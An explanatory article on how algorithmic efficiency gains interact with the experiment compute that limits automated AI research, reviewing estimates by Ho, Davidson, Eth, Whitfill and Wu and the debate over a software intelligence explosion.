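# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the limit that experiment compute sets on automated AI research

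## Experiments, training runs and effective compute

Experiment compute is the computing capacity that an AI laboratory uses for trial runs and tests, rather than for the final training of models it releases. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) see signs over the past year of a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Laboratories still have to test each new idea by training or running models, so their supply of chips limits how many ideas they can test. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, so they might loosen this limit without new hardware, but researchers disagree about how much.

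### What an experiment is

A neural network learns when a training program repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, using a large body of data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or roughly 3 × 10²² a year, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a single H100 more than three hundred years, so laboratories spread such runs over thousands of chips.

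Researchers can seldom work out on paper whether a change to this process will help, so they make the change, train a model and measure the result. In an ablation, they train the same model with and without one component, keep everything else equal, and compare the results. In a scaling study, they train a series of increasingly large models with the same recipe and fit a curve relating compute to performance, which they use to predict how the recipe would perform in a much larger run. Reinforcement-learning trials start from an existing model. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers then vary the tasks or the scoring and repeat the trial. Much of the compute in such a trial goes to generating the attempts, which is inference (running a trained model), and comparatively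 little goes to updating the parameters.

A frontier training run is the largest final training run that a laboratory carries out at a given time. It uses the same chips and arithmetic as an experiment, but it happens rarely and produces a model for release, whereas an experiment mostly produces knowledge and its model is discarded. Most experiments are far smaller than a frontier run, but some have to be large because researchers do not know how an innovation will work at full size until they scale it up, as Anson Ho explains in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). Together, experiments also use most of the compute. They took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

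### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so *A* doubles when half the compute suffices. Their simplest illustration is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

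Suppose that training a model to pass an exam takes 1,000 units of compute with an old method and 250 with a new one. Algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because a laboratory using the old method would need four times the compute to match it. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory with 1,000 units that adopts the new method has 4,000 units of effective compute relative to the old method.

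That laboratory can use the gain to train a model that passes the examination with 250 units, leaving 750 over, or it can use all 1,000 units to train a more capable model that would have needed 4,000 units under the old method. Both are benefits, but only the first frees compute, and much of the disagreement about experiments is about whether research requires the first kind of training run or the second.

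Real algorithmic gains can be large. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 7×, with an interval from 3× to 46×. On the paper's trend, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were worth about 22,000 times more compute. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and the paper acknowledges that no modern model in its data matched an old one with anything close to 22,000 times less compute.

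### How fast efficiency improves

The most direct way to measure *A* is to hold performance constant and retrain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applies this method to image recognition. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later designs and counted the FLOP each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Even with this method, the result depends on small choices. AlexNet reached almost all of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30×.

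Retraining every language model costs too much, so researchers estimate efficiency gains statistically. Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores on two standard text collections. They began with a known scaling law, in which a model's prediction error falls as its parameters and training data grow. They then assumed that each passing year multiplies a model's "effective" parameters and "effective" data by constant factors, which they estimated by fitting the law to the scores. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, the two rates combine into one for effective compute. They estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, which most later authors round to 3×, with an interval of about 1.8× to 6.3×. The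 figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI capability, create a difficulty for anyone who wants to extend such a series, because models soon reach full marks on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* follows a simple line,

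*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k* they needed models that differed only in compute, and they had three usable sets: the original LLaMA models from Meta, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives the yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability, e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

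The estimate's main weakness is its sensitivity to *k*, which is in the denominator of an exponent. With the growth of *b* held at 0.297, changing *k* from the LLaMA 2 value of 0.20 to the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12 raises the estimate from about 4× to about 12× a year. When Ho and colleagues also recalculated *b* for each family, they obtained 4× from LLaMA 2 and 20× from LLaMA 3.1, with intervals that together span 1× to 50×. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to discard it. The headline estimate deserves some caution because it depends on twelve models from one company.

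Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10× a year, counting all training compute including post-training, with an 80% credible interval from 2× to 50×. This is a judgement rather than a new calculation, and Ho says that it is uncertain and could change from one day to the next. The earlier estimates largely miss post-training, although the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho's three figures (3×, 6× and 10×) are also not fully independent, since he is first author of both papers and sole author of the essay.

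Other estimates are similar or much higher. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* records a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has been falling. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware (about 1.3× a year), the fall implies an algorithmic gain of 3.22× a year for models with public weights. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the closeness of this figure to the pre-training rate as agreement between two separate ways of measuring. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. For each capability level, it tracks the cheapest model so far to reach that level. The trends differ between levels, and the 60× is an average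 of them, with weights that the author describes as subjective.

### Why the error bars are so wide

Across the studies that Ho collected, the intervals span roughly 1.1× to 300× a year. The most obvious cause is missing data. An estimate requires each model's training compute, capability and release date, and laboratories often do not disclose training compute. With few data points, a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year.

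A second difficulty is that newer models were usually both larger and better designed, so a regression cannot easily separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more training compute. Statistical models rely on assumptions to do this, some of which are plainly false. The 2024 paper assumes that software quality depends only on the date, which implies that every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at the evaluation nonprofit METR, has argued that this could bias the result heavily in either direction, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating to his own paper. When he later updated the data, the central estimate remained 3×, but the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64×.

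It is also unclear what the measured rate includes. Some of it is better data, which the 2024 method cannot separate from better use of data. Some may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, because analysts usually count the smaller model's compute but not the stronger model's. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which inflates any rate based on test scores. The line in the Rosetta Stone paper rests on the assumption that a gain is equally large in small and big training runs, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports experiments in which the gain grows with scale.

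This evidence supports an estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains about as precise as "several times a year", which is the wording Ho prefers. His essay includes a simple comparison: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Working back from that gap gives gains of 2× to 5× a year.

### One hundred units of research compute

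Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute and its methods become 3× as efficient each year. After about two years, they will be ten times as efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that a model that required 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would require only about 1,000 in 2024. Can the laboratory run ten times as many experiments after those two years?

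Suppose each experiment trains a model to a set capability, which takes 1 unit of compute at the start, and the laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, each experiment takes a tenth of a unit, so the laboratory can run 1,000. The gain therefore loosens the compute limit for these fixed-capability experiments.

Now suppose that an experiment is informative only if it uses at least a tenth of the compute of the frontier training run, and that the frontier run takes 50 units from a separate budget. Each experiment then needs 5 units, so the laboratory can run 20. After the gain, the laboratory still uses 50 units for its frontier run because it wants the better model that those units now produce. Each experiment therefore still needs 5 units, and the laboratory can still run only 20. Each experiment involves a more capable model than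 before, which has some value.

The two cases are the ends of a range, and a single exponent can describe where between them a laboratory lies. Let the number of useful experiments grow in proportion to

*K* × *A*^η,

where *K* is research compute and η (eta) is the pass-through to experiments. The symbol is this reference's own notation and not a standard one. With η = 1, efficiency gains carry over fully and a tenfold rise in *A* gives ten times the experiments. With η = 0 it gives none. With η = 0.5 it gives about three times as many.

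Laboratories run both kinds of experiment, so η may not be constant. If every promising idea requires ten fixed-capability trials at 1 unit of compute each and one near-frontier test at 5 units, each idea takes 15 units to check, and a laboratory with 100 units can check between six and seven. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the ten small trials take 1 unit in total, the large test still takes 5, and the laboratory can check nearly 17 ideas. That is 2.5 times as many, equivalent to an η of about 0.4. After a hundredfold gain it can check about 19.6, and no further gain can raise the number above 20, because the near-frontier tests alone would use all 100 units. In a case like this, η falls towards zero as *A* rises, so an estimate from the past would overstate what later gains can do unless researchers find ways to make the large tests smaller or rarer.

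### Why the question assumes fixed hardware

All these examples keep the laboratory at 100 units because they assume fixed hardware, meaning that the stock of chips does not grow while the software improves. This assumption would be a poor forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5× a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3× a year.

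Assuming fixed hardware isolates the effect of efficiency gains. If a laboratory triples both its chips and its efficiency in the same year, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a rise in the number of its experiments. Some forecasters also expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate progress by improving AI software without additional hardware. Judging that claim requires holding hardware constant. Cunningham and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

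In *GATE*, hardware improvements raise the performance only of chips that a laboratory has yet to buy, while software improvements raise the value of every chip it already owns. A new training method can therefore spread through an existing data centre long before the next one opens. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the net effect of algorithmic gains to an increase in the hardware fleet. This comparison works for fixed-capability experiments but not for near-frontier ones, because more chips would let the laboratory run more experiments that use the same amount of physical compute, whereas a better algorithm would not change that number.

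## The view that cheaper experiments loosen the limit

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known case that better algorithms could free AI research from its compute limit. They conclude that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating if AI systems could carry out every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They also examine two obstacles, the compute that experiments need and the time it takes to train each new model. Davidson returned to the first obstacle a few days later in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He presents the note as rough work for discussion and regards scarce compute as the best objection to his own view.

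### A ceiling on the pace of research

The objection starts from the need to test every idea by experiment. A laboratory with a million automated researchers could remove the waste from its experiments, but after that, more researchers would only lengthen the queue of untested ideas. Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed supply of chips would slow.

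Epoch AI made a more precise version of this argument, and Davidson sets out to answer that one. It uses a constant-elasticity production function, a formula with which economists relate output to labour and capital. Applied to AI research, the formula is

*Y* = [*αK*^ρ + (1 − *α*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is cognitive labour (human or automated) and *α* is the weight on compute. The units are chosen so that *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. It carries the same information as the elasticity of substitution σ, since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one sets a ceiling.

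If *L* grows without limit while *K* stays at 1, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches a ceiling of *α*^(1/ρ), set by the compute term alone. With ρ = −0.2, *L*^ρ is 0.63 for ten times today's labour and 0.25 for a thousand times. Davidson sets *α* at 0.5, which means that a small increase in either input would help equally today. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is then 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6× today's pace. With ρ = −0.2, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32×. Adding researchers, or making them cleverer or faster, could not raise progress above this ceiling.

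Epoch took its value of −0.4 for ρ from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson reports that other economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2× and 100×. With a ceiling near 2×, a software intelligence explosion would hardly get started.

A laboratory would also approach its ceiling slowly as it added labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands of people. If that means a thousandfold increase in labour, the formula with ρ = −0.2 gives a pace of about 10×, and even a 100,000-fold increase gives only 20×. The automated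 researchers would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If they took half of the compute now used for experiments, the ceiling would fall from 32× to 16×.

The ceiling is very sensitive to *α*, which Davidson treats as less important than ρ. With ρ at −0.2, a weight of 0.7 on compute gives a ceiling of about 6×, while a weight of 0.3 gives more than 400×. The 6× and 32× figures therefore depend on assuming equal weights as well as on the economic evidence about ρ.

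### Counting experiments instead of compute

Davidson replies that the formula uses the wrong input. Compute matters to researchers because it lets them run experiments, and fixed-capability experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Both inputs to research would then rise during a software intelligence explosion, whereas the objection assumes that one of them cannot.

In the earlier example, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency let a laboratory run ten times as many fixed-capability experiments. If *E*, the number of experiments relative to today, replaces *K* in the formula, the ceiling becomes *α*^(1/ρ) × *E*. With ρ = −0.2, the tenfold gain raises the ceiling from 32× to 320×. It also speeds up a laboratory well below its ceiling, raising the pace from about 10× to about 60× for one with a thousand times today's labour. A second tenfold gain would lift the ceiling to 3,200×,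 so although a ceiling exists at any given moment, software progress keeps raising it.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling with today's number of experiments | Ceiling with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× | 20× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7× | 57× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 320× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024× | 10,240× |

Davidson suggests two ways to include this effect in a forecast. A forecaster can raise the estimate of ρ, or leave ρ unchanged and replace compute with the number of experiments. Doing both would count the same gain twice.

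The ceiling rises from 32× to 320× only if efficiency gains carry over fully to experiments (η = 1). With η = 0.5, it rises only to about 100×. For the laboratory that needed one near-frontier test for each idea, it would rise only to 80×. The argument also assumes that experiments at a fixed level of capability stay informative as the best models improve. A laboratory might repeat its 2024 experiments with a hundredth of the compute and learn very little from them.

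Davidson anticipates the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. He answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller ones, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's results in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depend heavily on this question. They estimate that compute and labour are strong substitutes in their baseline model, but strong complements once they account for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments.

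Eth and Davidson had made the same argument in a simpler form. If better algorithms let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, then everyone with a laptop can run GPT-3-sized experiments. They accept that later ideas may take more experiments to find, but this would defeat their argument only if the number of experiments needed grew faster than the compute per experiment fell. They also concede in a footnote that the gain could be smaller than it looks, because experiments on GPT-3-sized models may not be very informative when the best system is the size of a hypothetical GPT-12. Researchers may then need models closer to the size of a GPT-10.

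### Other ways round the limit

Davidson gives seven reasons for doubting the ceiling, in roughly reverse order of importance, and cheaper experiments are only one of them. He calls the last a "strongest link" argument. The production function is a weakest-link formula, since output stalls when either input does. But AI research has many routes to better systems, and laboratories need only one that works without much more compute. They might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, improve the software around a model (scaffolding), or set up a cycle in which models generate useful training data. Each route would have its own value of ρ, and laboratories would choose the most favourable.

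Eth and Davidson describe several such routes in more detail. Automated researchers could find bugs and design flaws before an experiment starts, watch it as it runs, and stop it once the important results are in. They could put more effort into fine-tuning (short additional training of an existing model), prompting and scaffolding, which generally need little compute. Eth and Davidson also consider a return to systems that people, or AI systems, design explicitly instead of training. For decades AI researchers have done best with methods that use more and more compute, but compute was also growing much faster than the number of researchers. If labour became abundant while compute stayed fixed, labour-intensive methods might become more competitive.

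The weakness of this argument is that prompting and scaffolding may escape the compute limit and still run out of improvements early. Eth and Davidson accept that having to use workarounds could slow progress substantially. They express this through *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Allowing for fixed hardware, they lower their best guess for *r* to between about 0.5 and 2. The low end applies if progress needs large experiments, and the high end if prompting and scaffolding can produce large improvements. In their model, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, so this range includes both outcomes.

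Davidson also questions whether the economic estimates of ρ apply to AI research. The estimates usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Davidson is also right that they measure the effect of adding workers and omit the effect of making workers cleverer or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

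Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero, the value at which the ceiling disappears. Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Chad Jones, who suggested that firms cannot use a sudden increase in labour well at first but later invent production methods that suit it. Davidson thinks that fast automated researchers could reorganise AI research this way in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because finding out which new research methods work could itself require experiments.

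His remaining argument is that the ceilings are too low to believe. He finds a maximum speed below 10× implausible, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers, and doubts anything below 30×. He bases these judgements on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and considers that position worth exploring.

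### Shorter training runs

The second obstacle is training time. Training a leading model can occupy a large data centre for months, and if every generation of AI researchers had to wait that long for its successor, each cycle of the feedback loop would take at least as long as a training run. Eth and Davidson apply the same reasoning as they do to experiments, arguing that a more efficient algorithm reaches a given capability sooner on the same chips.

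A lab can divide an efficiency gain between speed and capability. In their example, training runs take two months before algorithms become 30× more efficient. The lab could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If each run takes a constant fraction *k* of the time of the one before, the total time for any number of runs cannot exceed the length of the first run divided by (1 − *k*). If the first run takes two months, an unlimited sequence of runs would fit into 20 months with *k* = 0.9, or eight months with *k* = 0.75.

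Shortening training runs can use up only a small part of an efficiency gain. A laboratory that gains 30× and chooses *k* = 0.9 keeps a factor of 27 for capability. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent one, as long as returns to research are high enough.

Their main text states the condition too loosely, because it requires only that each run be somewhat faster than the last. Runs of 2 months, 1 month, two-thirds of a month, half a month and so on meet that condition and approach zero length, yet their total time grows without limit. The calculation in their footnote is sound because it assumes that runs shrink by a constant proportion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. He shows that, however quickly improvements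 grow, progress cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He also expects that any faster-than-exponential period will most likely end when developers can no longer shorten the loop. Progress could still accelerate greatly before then.

### Davidson's own estimate

Overall, Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. His earlier report with Eth in effect assumed 0, which he now considers probably a bit too high. He adds that the choice within this range makes little difference early on, while automated labour is between ten and a thousand times the human contribution. This holds in the formula for a tenfold increase, which gives a pace of 2.8× with ρ = −0.2 and 3.2× with ρ = 0. But a thousandfold increase already gives 10× and 32×, and a 100,000-fold increase gives 20× and 316×. The compute limit therefore begins to matter somewhat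 earlier than he suggests, at least when the number of experiments stays fixed.

He defines a software intelligence explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude (100,000×) in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. He puts the chance of this happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, and calls the numbers very tentative. At the rates of algorithmic progress in the previous section, an increase that large would take about ten years at 3× a year, or five years at 10× a year.

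That uncertainty about the current rate also affects how much a ceiling would limit progress. At a ceiling of 5.7×, a laboratory would improve its software by nearly three orders of magnitude in a year if today's rate is 3× a year, and by more than five if it is 10×, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the first training run takes two months and each later one is a tenth shorter, a laboratory can complete eight runs in the year. If all progress had to come through new training runs, software would have to improve more than fourfold with each one to reach the larger gain.

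### What Eth and Davidson have written since

Davidson's later work has not settled the question. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But their model covers research in several sectors and lets higher economic output pay for more research, so it does not isolate what software can do on fixed hardware. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI builds on Eth and Davidson's *r*, but models only the compute that runs automated researchers and explicitly leaves out the possibility that experiment compute is the bottleneck.

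The most recent article that Eth and Davidson co-authored, published by Chan and colleagues in September 2026 with 22 authors, is more guarded than the 2025 note. It describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. According to the article, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments do need this, and ask for more data. Their supplementary material still lists cheaper experiments among the possible ways around the limit, along with better extrapolation, research that relies less on compute, and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments.

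One of the article's notes addresses Davidson's reply in the context of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, in which the size of useful experiments scales with that of frontier training runs. In that analysis, better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they make research and training more efficient in the same proportion. In 2025 Davidson wrote that the falling cost of experiments completely undercut the sceptical argument, whereas in the joint article the effect of that falling cost depends on how large useful experiments have to be. The article has 22 authors, so its wording may be a compromise and does not show that Davidson has changed his mind.

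## The view that frontier-sized experiments stay as scarce as before

On the opposing view, a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers can trust only tests reasonably close in size to the frontier training run. In that case, better algorithms do not increase the number of useful tests a laboratory can run, as in the earlier example with 100 units of research compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* states this view formally and tries to test it with data from AI laboratories.

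### Why the gain cancels

Whitfill and Wu measure a laboratory's supply of near-frontier experiments as

*E* = *x* × *K*_res / *K*_tra,

where *K*_res is the compute it uses for research, *K*_tra is the compute of its frontier training, and *x* is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller tests. If only full-sized tests are informative, *x* is 1. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from tests a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000.

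According to a footnote, algorithmic advances do not improve this ratio. When algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor *A*, effective research compute becomes *A* × *K*_res and effective training compute becomes *A* × *K*_tra. *A* cancels in the ratio, so the pass-through to experiments, η, is zero.

A laboratory with 300 units of research compute and a frontier run of 100 units can run three frontier-sized experiments. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, its research compute is worth 3,000 of the old units and its frontier run is worth 1,000, so it can still run only three. If the laboratory instead trains models only as capable as the old one, each run takes 10 of its 300 units, so it can run thirty.

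The cancellation therefore depends on how the laboratory uses the gain, and it has options between the two extremes. It could cut the frontier run to 50 units, which would still have five times the effective compute of the old run, and do six frontier-sized experiments instead of three. A laboratory in a close race may not want to give up half of its possible progress. The extra experiments may also be less useful than they seem, because algorithms that suit a model like GPT-2 might be bad for one like GPT-4, an effect that Whitfill and Wu mention but leave out of their equations. Findings from thirty 10-unit experiments might then need rechecking when the laboratory returns to 100-unit runs, so freezing the target would only postpone some of the large tests.

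Being able to extrapolate does not by itself weaken the argument. If *x* is 1,000, the laboratory can run 3,000 informative experiments both before and after the gain. That number rises only if researchers get better at extrapolating, which would increase *x*.

### Two answers from the same data

The next question is whether extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. To answer it, Whitfill and Wu use the same kind of production function as Davidson and estimate the elasticity of substitution σ from the choices that laboratories made. A company that wants to keep its costs down will buy more of an input when its relative price falls, and the size of the shift shows how easily one input replaces the other. Their basic equation is

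ln(*K*_res / *H*) = σ ln(*w* / *r*) + constant,

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. In a second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. Each of these costs *r* × *K*_tra / *x*, so the equation gains a further term, (1 − σ) ln *K*_tra.

The data cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one laboratory in one year, although the years listed for the four laboratories add up to only 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a commercial database, and include staff who do no research. Training compute comes from Epoch AI's list of notable models. Wages come from company accounts where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute comes from the rental rates of the chips each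 laboratory was probably using.

With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

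If compute and labour were perfect complements, the limit would be far stricter than any Davidson considered. In his formula, the ceiling on the pace of research falls towards 1× as σ approaches zero, so even an unlimited number of automated researchers would not speed up progress unless they had more experiments to run. But the estimate is very uncertain. Whitfill and Wu also report a wider standard error of 0.42, from simulations that allow for errors in the data. Two of these standard errors above the estimate, σ is about 0.74 and the ceiling is roughly 7× if compute and labour have equal weights. The frontier-experiment estimate is therefore compatible both with no acceleration and with the 6× ceiling that follows from Epoch's original argument.

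The two versions give different results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as companies do when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one. But frontier runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the cost of each frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Measured this way, laboratories spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if researchers' work could not replace it.

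The same facts can support both conclusions. Suppose that over some period wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, the frontier run and research compute both grow tenfold, the number of staff doubles, and algorithmic efficiency quadruples.

| Input to research | Price relative to wages | Quantity per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Half | 5× | 2.3 |
| Fixed-capability experiments | One eighth | 20× | 1.4 |
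| Frontier-sized experiments | 5× | Half | 0.43 |

The middle row matters most for Davidson's reply, since he argues that the true input is the number of experiments at a fixed level of capability. Neither regression measures this. In the invented case, the middle row gives a σ above 1, so compute and labour are still substitutes, but weaker ones than the raw-compute figure suggests. The right row depends on which experiments researchers learn from, and spending data don't show which those are.

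### How much the estimates can bear

The weakest part of the study is its measure of research compute, which Whitfill and Wu call the coarsest of their variables. Their only figure came from the news outlet The Information, which reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year.

This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. But the second regression also has training compute on both sides, since the outcome is training compute divided by three and by headcount, and training compute is one of the explanatory variables. In a standard regression, training compute then drops out of the outcome, so the estimated σ is the relation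 between headcount and prices with its sign reversed, and it doesn't reflect how much compute any laboratory used for research. A σ of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, headcount was about 1% higher when wages were 10% higher relative to the price of compute.

The same overlap undermines a reason for preferring the second version. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute as a control completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if the raw-compute version is correct. But a control that is also part of the outcome is likely to change the estimate whichever version is correct. The overlap also helps explain why the second regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

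The estimate is also in tension with the assumption behind it. If staff and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements, and the number of such experiments never changed, laboratories would have had no reason to hire. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite headcount growth of two to three times a year at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Either the number of experiments grew, each experiment needed more people than before, or extra staff were useful even without more experiments.

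Epoch's later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 implies a ratio of 9:1, which is 27 times the earlier 1:3. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Epoch counts any training that did not directly shape a released model as experimental, and a company might well record some of that as training in its accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios to Epoch's for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

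The size of the ratio does not affect σ, because multiplying research compute by 27 in every row changes only the constant in the equation. A change in the ratio over time would affect it. The later figures suggest that recent ratios are similar across developers, but they do not show what the ratio was in 2014 or 2018. In the invented case above, if research compute had grown fivefold while the frontier run grew tenfold, the raw-compute σ would fall from 2.3 to 1.3 and the frontier-sized σ would rise from 0.43 to 0.86. Both would be closer to 1, which would remove much of the contrast between them.

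The estimate for near-frontier experiments stays close to zero or below it when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024, use only DeepMind's better wage data (11 observations), or use local wages to correct for the possibility that research productivity drives both wages and compute use. The raw-compute estimate is less stable, falling to 1.49 for the years from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all the checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which makes compute and labour mild complements even without the near-frontier assumption.

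In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. They propose ways to get better evidence. The most direct is for a laboratory to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI labour instead of human labour would reduce the cost. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the 2025 findings as a range from perfect complements to substitutes, which is a fair reading.

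### Whether the argument proves too much

Davidson's main objection to the near-frontier argument is based on history rather than regressions. Near-frontier experiments became rarer over a decade in which he sees no slowdown in algorithmic progress, so he says the argument "proves too much". In his Forethought note, he counts an experiment as near-frontier if it uses, for example, 1% of a laboratory's compute. He thinks these experiments became rarer because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute.

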